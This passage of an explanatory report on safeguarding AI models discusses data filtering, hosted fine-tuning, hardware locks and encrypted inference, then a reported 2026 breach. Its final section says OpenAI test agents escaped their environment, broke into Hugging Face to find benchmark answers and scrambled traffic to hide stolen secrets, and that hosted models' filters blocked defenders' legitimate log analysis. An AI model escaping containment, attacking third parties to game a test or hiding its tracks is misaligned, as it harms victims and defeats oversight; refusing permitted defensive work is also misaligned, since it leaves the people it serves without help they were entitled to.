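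There are several possible reasons. OpenAI's filter may have removed less. gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a larger model may learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. The altered copy of gpt-oss had also been trained with a web browser, which would have let it look up much of what the filter had removed. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they have no unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison. Casper and colleagues also complain that developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

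Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do such research but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Her co-author O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he hadn't seen much about data filtering from developers of open models.

Anthropic has published some figures. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Its score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing earns 25%, they count only the part of the score above that:

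share removed = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

For Anthropic's model, this gives 2.9 / 8.7, or 33%. The same formula gives 42% for the strong *Deep Ignorance* filter with the options visible, and 100% with the options hidden. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a one-third reduction would leave most of the measured knowledge in place.

Anthropic's researchers found no significant loss on prose, code or general knowledge at this setting. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology. They also found that a classifier's accuracy on sample documents did not reliably predict how well it worked as a filter. The most accurate classifier on artificial examples slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions when they added it as a second check on real data. They did not test whether fine-tuning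 restores the knowledge, which matters less to Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, than to a developer who plans to publish them.

### Finer filters and other subjects

Removing a whole document from the training data because of two dangerous paragraphs also discards its useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier used the context on both sides of a word, because "virus" may appear in an article on influenza or one on computer security.

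The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two medical exams and gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It kept its other abilities apart from a slight loss in biology. Removing whole documents was less effective, lowering performance on medical text only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

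The factor of 7,000 measures how inefficiently a model learns medicine from data with medicine removed, not how much harder it is to add medicine later. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, they compared how much text each needed to catch up. Compared with a model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much text, and the model trained without medical words and phrases needed 13 times as much.

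In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At one billion parameters, the model that was only filtered needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, while the model with the extra steps needed 2.09 million. The extra steps also made the model lose somewhat more of its ordinary biology knowledge than filtering alone did.

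Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. Some developers already leave out viral data as a safeguard, but nobody had measured how well this works in models of different sizes. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. This reduced performance on viruses more in larger models and barely changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored its language-modelling performance and cost between $47 and $79.

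The table compares these results. Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost for the protein model and the upper limit for biological threats. The two estimates for medicine use the $3 hourly price and processor speed from the previous section.

| Subject left out | Parameters | Later training text | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Under $100 |
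| Viral proteins | 3 billion | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |
| Medicine, filter only | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Under 1 cent |
| Medicine, filter and suppression | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | About 9 cents |

The medical figures look far worse than the figure for biological threats, and the size of the models explains only part of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, but it has to know the facts to answer exam questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the model with the extra suppression was still worse than the filtered one at medical questions when the attack ended, long after it had caught up at predicting the papers. The 100,000 tokens therefore probably understate how much training it takes to restore useful knowledge. Still, a student with the right texts could afford to restore it, whichever of these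 methods was used.

It is also unclear whether filtering will protect larger models better. Filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as both grow. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering was slightly lower for larger models, falling from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens. Filtering was harder to undo in larger protein models. The *Deep Ignorance* results don't resolve the question because the models were all the same size. They were also weak for their size, with the unfiltered one scoring 53% on the full biology exam, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B. The tests were multiple-choice exams, which show little about whether a model could help somebody through a long project.

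The ease of restoring knowledge is partly an advantage for honest users. A vaccine company that fine-tuned a TAR model on its own papers risked ruining the model. The company should be able to teach a filtered model the missing virology, although it would have to pay for the training and might not notice every gap.

### Facts, attitudes and hacking

Filtering training data is much less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at keeping out specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined two models with 1.7 billion parameters that another team had trained, one of them without toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning could make the filtered model comply with harmful requests almost as easily as the unfiltered one. It was also easier to get the filtered model to misbehave by putting examples in the prompt.

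Filtering training data may work better against dangerous knowledge than against insults or compliance with harmful requests, because those behaviours don't require precise information. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never reads them can't work it out, but it can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any large body of human writing. Some researchers also think a model has to see bad behaviour in training before it can learn to recognise and reject it, in which case filtering could weaken its refusals.

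Rathi and Radford found that a developer can still train a model to refuse questions on a subject filtered out of its training data. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model whose training data had only medical words and phrases removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model whose data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the first model had simply learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. It was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't train it to answer questions about one and refuse the other.

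How much is removed also matters. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic within a field does not. This is a problem for developers, who would prefer to remove a few dangerous topics and keep the rest of biology.

Cybersecurity knowledge is even harder to filter out, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question because attack and defence are closely intertwined. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw has to understand how somebody could exploit it, and attackers can find targets in the same public warnings that companies use to learn what to repair. Filtering out all of this material would produce a model that writes insecure code and can't check it for flaws.

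Even very strict filtering of training data might not keep a model from learning to hack. Much of the skill is reading code closely and noticing where it does something its author didn't intend, which a model can learn from ordinary programming. A model can also practise on a computer and learn from the error messages when an attempt fails. It can't practise biology in the same way, because it can't run a laboratory experiment by itself using only text. To prevent hacking, a developer might have to keep the model from learning to program, and few people would download a model that can't program.

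## Hosted models that outsiders can change only through the developer

A developer that finds none of these protections strong enough can keep the weights on its own servers. It can still let outsiders change the model by making changes on their behalf, as OpenAI does with its fine-tuning service. A customer sends in examples, OpenAI trains a copy of one of its models on them, and the customer uses the result over the internet. This limited kind of modification is available only while the developer offers it, and OpenAI is now closing its service to most customers.

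### Structured access

The idea behind such services is older than ChatGPT. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observes that a model is both a file and a tool. Anyone with the file can copy, inspect and alter it, while someone with access only to the tool can send it questions and read the answers. Structured access means giving people the tool without the file, and setting rules for how they use it.

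Some of the rules are use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what. The others, modification and reproduction controls, stop users from altering the model, or building a copy, to escape the use controls. Shevlane points out that a developer who doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could vet its customers and turn away those who want it for that purpose, instead of removing medicine from the training data.

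He doubts that publishing only part of a system achieves the same thing. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Only people who found a substitute for that code online could use the chatbot, so withholding the code did not separate good uses from bad ones.

Structured access can include modification. Shevlane suggested that customers could propose changes "at arm's length", with the developer vetting each one on safety and ethical grounds. Laboratories that make DNA to order already similarly screen orders before filling them.

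### What happens to a customer's request

Suppose the bakery wants GPT-4.1 to answer customers in the shop's style. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the bakery needs a file of at least ten examples, each pairing a question with a good answer, though 50 is a better starting point.

The provider screens this file first. Microsoft, which sells a similar service through its cloud business Azure, stops the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity. It tells the customer which categories it found, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job.

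If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model on its own machines, using the base model and training method the bakery chose. The bakery then receives a model name, which it uses to send the model questions. OpenAI also keeps copies of the model from the last three passes through the examples, in case an earlier one works better, but the bakery can't download any of them.

OpenAI then tests the finished model in 13 safety categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. None of the 13 categories concerns food allergies, so an assistant that wrongly says a cake is nut-free would probably pass. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests.

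Checks continue while people use a hosted model. OpenAI describes such checks for GPT-5, which is newer than the models its customers can fine-tune. Software sorts requests by risk and currently looks mainly for suspicious biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning e-mail. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. A business can attach an anonymous label to each of its users so OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole business.

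Some of these defences are possible only because the provider does the training. It can reject training examples, add safety examples of its own, and test the result before anyone uses it. DeepSeek could do none of this when Perplexity retrained R1. Monitoring and withdrawal depend on control of the computers that run the model, so a provider would keep both even if it stopped offering fine-tuning.

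Researchers have shown that screening can fail, and Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of disguised harmful training data as an open problem. Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute, argues that the risks of closed models that customers can fine-tune are much closer to those of open models than policymakers assume. This is true when the model is being modified, since a customer whose bad examples pass screening can end up with a badly behaved model. But the provider can still see later requests to the model and delete it, which it couldn't do with a downloaded copy.

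Screening also stops harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected clean training data that complied with its policies. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported that a model had failed the safety tests although an earlier one, trained on the same examples, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. These are customers' own accounts, and nobody else on the forum could check the data, but a customer who is wrongly blocked has no other way to get the model trained.

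### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI began winding down self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026. The table combines the wind-down timetable with the shutdown dates in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models due for retirement.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
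| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions |

A fine-tuned model lasts only as long as the model it came from. If the bakery fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day, the bakery can use the result for little more than a week. OpenAI recommends the newer GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but the supervised fine-tuning service accepts only models from the GPT-4.1 family.

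OpenAI also gave short notice. Its policy promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it gave three months' notice that GPT-4.1 would be retired on 14 October 2026. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer had asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would go to waste, and another expected six months' warning.

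The bakery still has its examples, so it could put a few in the instructions sent with each question to GPT-6 Luna, or train an open-weight model on all of them. But either way it would have to test the new assistant from the beginning, including on allergies.

### What outsiders give up

Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its weights. Shevlane thinks a developer could give researchers part of what they need by running the researchers' analysis tools on the model and sending back the results. This would help with questions the developer is willing to have answered, but an outsider who suspects the developer of hiding something would still need its permission to look.

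Customers also can't refuse a change indefinitely. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and records replacements in June, August and October 2026. A business that needs stable behaviour can choose a dated version instead, but only until OpenAI retires it.

The same control also lets developers repair their models for customers. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. Customers received the fix automatically, though OpenAI advised those who work with images to rerun their tests.

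Complaints sometimes persuade a developer to restore a model. OpenAI (2026) recounts that it withdrew GPT-4o around the launch of GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time and preferred it to the new model. It later set 13 February 2026 as the date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users had no copy of the model that they could keep using after its removal.

Dependence on one company matters most when the company makes a mistake. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual user whose label its system has blocked, so a false alarm could shut that person out permanently. A provider's checks can also block urgent, legitimate requests, including those from security teams under attack.

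Shevlane considers the objection that this centralises power in the hands of developers. He replies that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how anyone else uses it. He also doesn't think wide availability necessarily helps the weak, since an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss. He wants governments or independent bodies to set the rules of access. These points answer the assumption that openness automatically spreads power, but they don't justify leaving the decisions to a company. OpenAI sets its own notice periods and can apparently depart from them.

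### If somebody steals the weights

The protections of a hosted model last only while the provider alone has the weights. Someone who steals them can do whatever a person who downloads an open model can do, without screening, monitoring or any risk of losing access. Honest customers would still have to go through the provider to change the model, so the only outsider able to modify it freely would be a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. The provider might not notice the theft, since the thief would only copy the weights.

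A model's size offers a little protection against theft. Copying a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would take roughly three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so a provider that limits and monitors large transfers out of its data centre has some chance of interrupting one. The provider also has to limit who can reach the weights, because an employee with legitimate access could carry them out on hard drives.

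A rival can also imitate a model by training a new one on its answers. Shevlane suggests limiting how many questions each customer may ask, which slows the copying but will also annoy customers who ask many questions for other reasons.

### Tying a model to particular hardware

Some businesses can't use a distant server. A self-driving car must work without a connection, and a hospital may not want patient records to leave the building. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tried to make models that a developer could hand over but would work properly only on approved processors.

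"Soft" locks make a model slow or inaccurate on unapproved processors. One version relies on the ability of some chips to skip weights that are zero. Researchers trained models to be accurate with one proportion of zeros and inaccurate with another. In one test, a small model that sorts photographs into ten categories kept its 93% accuracy in the approved form but fell to 10%, no better than guessing, in the other.

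An unapproved processor can imitate the approved one in software, but it runs more slowly. In tests on OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, processing a batch of text took 830 milliseconds instead of 436 under one kind of lock, and 1,098 instead of 584 under another. A thief would need roughly twice the computing time, paying $6 for work that costs an honest user $3. That might put off a hobbyist, but it wouldn't bother a company that had avoided the cost of training the model. In some tests, further training also restored most of the lost accuracy.

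The "hard" locks encrypt the weights with a key derived from the processor itself. One key comes from how many clock cycles the processor takes to do a long series of additions. This number identifies only a family of chips, and two different Nvidia cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave the same one. The key has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, so the researchers tried to make each wrong guess take a lot of work to recognise. A better key comes from tiny manufacturing differences that affect what a memory chip contains when it powers up. The researchers rate this lock as infeasible to break without the hardware.

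Clifford and colleagues describe the overheads as "negligible", but in their overview they rate them as "moderate" for two of the three hard locks. They tested the hard locks on an image model with little more than ten million weights, about a thousandth the size of a small chat model. One of the locks relies on rounding errors that vary with the software version, so a routine update could lock out the rightful owner.

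These methods don't protect against someone with physical access to the approved hardware, and the researchers say that none of them provides security on its own. They are meant to stop a thief who has the model file but not the machine. A paying customer, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic model locked to its scanner, has both and may well want to modify the model.

### Keeping some layers on a server

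A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. A developer can give the customer some of the layers and keep the rest on a server, so that neither part works alone. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference (2024)* presents one such system, called Marill. The early layers are public, and the customer runs them on its own computer. The customer's computer then sends the result into a joint encrypted calculation with the developer's private layers, gets back the next token, and repeats the process.

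The customer and the server therefore have to communicate for every token, which Casper and colleagues consider a fundamental handicap. The amount of data can be small. For a simple split of Llama-3-8B, without the encryption, it would be about 8 kilobytes per token. The waiting adds up, though. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 500 tokens takes an extra:

500 × 0.05 = 25 seconds

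Encrypting the exchange adds further work. The customer still needs a willing developer and a connection, so the design doesn't work where the connection drops, such as in a car in a tunnel.

It isn't clear how well the split protects the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion of a small model. Nobody yet understands well how much harder reconstruction becomes as the model or the hidden share grows. Holding back most of the layers is safer, but the result is very close to an ordinary hosted model.

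### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers that it can't read. Given encrypted versions of 3 and 4, for example, it can multiply them to produce an encrypted 12. A language model consists largely of additions and multiplications, so in principle a customer could run one without being able to read its weights. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer could publish an encrypted model while remaining the only one able to encrypt questions for it.

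*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) shows how slow encrypted computation can be. It solves the opposite problem, hiding the customer's question from a server that holds the weights in plain form, but the arithmetic is similar. An encrypted number can go through only a limited series of multiplications, 13 in this system, before the computer has to refresh it. Each refresh takes 0.37 seconds on one of Nvidia's H100 processors, around a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

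They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. By skipping unnecessary work and saving earlier results, they reduced the refreshes for each token from 11,751 to 1,072, and the time from 4,715 seconds to 544. Processing the question first takes another 4,630 seconds. A reply of 50 tokens, or two or three sentences, would need about:

4,630 + 49 × 544 ≈ 31,300 seconds

That is nearly nine hours, or $26 at $3 an hour, for a model that an ordinary laptop runs in moments. For Llama-3-8B, Kanpak and Unat project 26 minutes per token for the refreshes alone. Hiding the weights as well would probably take longer, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one.

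Even if the method ran a thousand times faster, the customer would gain little independence. The customer would supply the computing power but still need the developer to encrypt every question, so the developer could cut off access as easily as OpenAI can now. The method is better suited to Kanpak and Unat's purpose of keeping a customer's data private from the provider.

### The duty to resist unauthorised changes

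Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Their security measures must suit the circumstances and the risk, and where appropriate must deal with poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

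The word "unauthorised" means that a company may let a customer fine-tune its system, provided that strangers can't. The article also doesn't forbid building a high-risk system on an open-weight model, but a bank that assesses borrowers with gpt-oss-120b, for example, would have to protect its own copy.

Capability alone doesn't make a general chat assistant high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't protect the weights of most hosted models. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Since August 2025, it has required their providers to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure, including against theft.

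The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

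## The Hugging Face breach, where locked models refused the defenders

A hosted model's safeguards can also hinder people defending against an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. Hugging Face's security team asked hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai).

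### The attack and the first response

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, as 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a real, reported flaw in a popular program into a working attack. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters that normally stop dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

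*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the whole campaign at about four and a half days, including two and a half that the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems. The daily figure in the table comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report by the IT firm noze.

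| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First recovered action, before the agents reached Hugging Face |
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems; busiest day, with 7,677 actions |
| 13 July | The security team cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
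| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline |

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts and, in its first statement, credited them with exposing the break-in. Its later report was less favorable. According to noze, several security tools had detected signs of the attack, but the system didn't rate them as urgent enough, so nobody connected them while the agents were active.

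Hugging Face still stopped the attack before OpenAI got in touch. It revoked the stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys) and rebuilt the affected machines. Willison recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some of OpenAI's own credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. That was how OpenAI found out that the attacker was its own experiment.

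### Why the hosted models blocked the analysis

The team needed to know exactly what the agents had read, changed and stolen. Reviewing all 17,600 actions at one minute each would take a person about 293 hours, or more than seven 40-hour weeks, so Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the logs.

Hugging Face first tried frontier models from commercial providers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The disclosure does not name the models. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, citing CNBC, names Anthropic's Fable 5 as one of them, and CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable. According to noze, Hugging Face named both in its report of 27 July.

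A command that copies passwords looks the same in an attacker's instructions and in the victim's log. The filter can check only the text, and a customer who claims to be the victim may be lying. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers have tricked models into helping by posing as defenders, which makes AI companies wary of relaxing their safeguards.

The companies were also under political pressure. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's hacking safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its safeguards were robust. A month later David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, complained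 that such safeguards had "impaired defensive security". A provider whose product has just been blocked for being too permissive will probably choose an overly strict filter.

### What GLM-5.2 produced

Hugging Face's agents used GLM-5.2 to analyze the full log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the traces that would show whether the intruder had been elsewhere, identified the credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody repeated the analysis by hand for comparison, but the estimate is plausible given the size of the log.

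The agents had scrambled much of their traffic, so a plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. According to noze, the team used GLM-5.2 to help decode the rest. A company that relied on the text search alone could have left three quarters of the stolen secrets valid while believing it was safe.

The investigation found that the intruder had reached five datasets with answers to ExploitGym and another hacking test, CyberGym, but had not altered the public models and datasets that Hugging Face's users download. These findings come from Hugging Face, which has a reason to reassure its customers. In a separate post-mortem, described in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance instead counted three partial datasets, all from CyberGym. The Alliance compiled the post-mortem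 with Hugging Face's help, so it isn't fully independent either.

Because GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own machines, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. With a hosted model, the team would have sent its own keys to another business during the break-in, when some of them might still have worked. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the hosted models had also been slower and more expensive.

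Some accounts give the model too much credit. According to Mint's headline, GLM-5.2 stopped the attack, and Nvidia claims that Hugging Face used it to "contain the intrusion". Jernite did say that the model helped the team contain the attack very quickly, but Hugging Face's written statement credits it only with the analysis. That analysis could show the team where to look, but cutting off access, replacing keys and rebuilding machines were ordinary security work.

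GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face without any need to strip or retrain it. Hugging Face ran a version that Nvidia had compressed. This outside modification helped modestly by making a large model easier to run, but control over where the model ran mattered more.

### What one breach can and can't show

A safeguard that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers makes its users less secure when they most need help. The Hugging Face case is good evidence of this, although the company didn't say how much time it lost to blocked requests. Hugging Face reported the problem to the providers and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

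Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because it had processors and staff who run open models for a living. A hospital or a town council would probably have neither. In the comments on the company's statement, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would work for organisations without expensive hardware. Another replied that four small Nvidia desktop machines could run GLM-5.2. Nobody in the comments had tested a smaller model on an attack like this one.

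The case also doesn't isolate the effect of publishing weights. GLM-5.2 differed from the blocked models in where it ran and in how readily it answered questions about hacking. A hosted model with looser filters could have read the same logs. An open-weight model trained to refuse anything about hacking would have refused Hugging Face too, at least until somebody modified it. But open weights let the defender modify the model, or choose another, without waiting for a provider. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini that open models allowed the work "without asking anyone's permission".

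The attack came from two closed models whose owner had turned down their safeguards, although Hugging Face at first thought it might have come from an open model. OpenAI claims in its August technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the kind of filter that hindered the defenders would also have exposed the attack.

To decide whether open models favour defenders overall, one would have to measure their effect on both sides. Suppose companies suffer 100 serious breaches a year, and a new open model reduces the damage from each by 20% because victims can investigate faster. If the same model helps criminals carry out 25% more breaches, the total damage stays exactly where it was:

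100 × 1.25 × 0.8 = 100

Hugging Face's experience is one example of the 20%, but it provides no information about the 25%. There are reasons to think that number isn't zero, since thousands of stripped models are available for download, and GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, wrote working browser exploits in Anthropic's tests. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) wants policymakers to rely on tests of how much different models help attack and defence, designed with people who do this work. Such tests would be better evidence than any single breach.

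The answer also depends on whether the model is already public. Forbidding an American company to use GLM-5.2 weakens the company's defenses without stopping criminals, who can still download the model. Sherman points out that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the hosted models that had just refused to help it. It is harder to decide whether a developer should publish the next, more capable model, because both attackers and defenders would get it.

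### The letter and the alliance

American companies were already organising to defend open weights when the details of the breach came out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces their campaign to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. PPC Land also mentions reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

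The campaign produced the letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It began with 25 signatories, had 77 three days later, and passed 270 by 3 August. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also warn that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They oppose premature restrictions and ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power.

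The letter doesn't mention Hugging Face, but the breach supports its point about single points of failure. Several closed models failed the company in the same way at the same time because their providers had all built filters against the same kind of text. The breach gives less support to the claim that defenders need capabilities comparable to the attackers'. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was about as good as GPT-5.5, whereas the attacking agents used a newer OpenAI model and a still stronger one. Reading the logs afterwards evidently took less ability than carrying out the attack, though stopping such agents during an attack may take more.

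Nvidia made the breach central to its argument when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 100 founding partners, including Hugging Face, who plan to share open security tools. One contribution is Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for weights, which prevents a model file from running hidden code. Nvidia wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", but also says the world needs closed models.

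A safe file format and better tools for finding bugs help defenders and give attackers little. Publishing the weights of a model that is very good at hacking gives attackers a larger share of the benefit. The alliance supports both in the name of openness, but the case for the tools is considerably stronger.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied on the day of the launch in a post published by Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that they increase competition and give customers more control. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

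He disagrees with the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. A software company, by contrast, can sometimes fix a flaw within hours and send the fix to its users over the internet. Broad access could therefore favour defenders in software but attackers in biology.

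Amodei's example is therefore a good reply to a general claim about openness, but it doesn't answer Hugging Face's complaint about cybersecurity. His post does not discuss the breach, although the blocked models reportedly included his company's own. He hopes to settle the question with mandatory tests, which would need to check whether models help defenders, because a model could pass every test for refusing to help attackers and still be useless to a company that has just been attacked.

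### Who stood to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. The table lists the main interests.

| Company | Part in the dispute | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Signed the letter and joined the alliance | Its business depends on people sharing open models |
| Nvidia | Signed the letter and launched the alliance | Sells the processors that run models of every kind, and has since agreed to buy Hugging Face |
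| Microsoft | Led the work on the letter | Rents computing power to businesses that run AI models |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter and offers vetted access | Earns most of its money from hosted models and is preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Anthropic | Declined to sign and published its own position | Sells hosted models, which cheaper open ones could undercut, and is also preparing to sell shares |
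| Zhipu | Published GLM-5.2 | Gains customers and investors from the publicity |

This kind of prediction has limits, since OpenAI and Google both signed the letter even though they mostly sell closed models. But signing required little of them, because the letter is a request that the government not restrict open models and doesn't oblige anyone to publish one.

Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. He does want to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese companies from using American models' answers on an industrial scale to train their own. Both measures would also help his business by slowing some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. He defends them on grounds of national security, and the commercial benefit doesn't make those grounds false.

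Zhipu's gain was perhaps the most straightforward. CNA reports that Zhipu's shares had risen nearly nine-fold since their January debut, and that the company had raised about $4 billion in a share sale earlier in July. Most of that rise came before the breach, so Hugging Face's endorsement added to Zhipu's existing success.

### Vetted access for defenders

A provider can also check who its customers are and relax its safeguards only for those it approves. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It admitted Hugging Face after the breach and invited other defenders to apply.

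This is technically easy when the safeguards are outside the model. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* explains that Anthropic limits access to Mythos 5 and runs Fable 5 on the same underlying model, with added filters for hacking and other dangerous subjects. A provider can therefore offer the filtered version to the public and the less filtered one to approved security teams.

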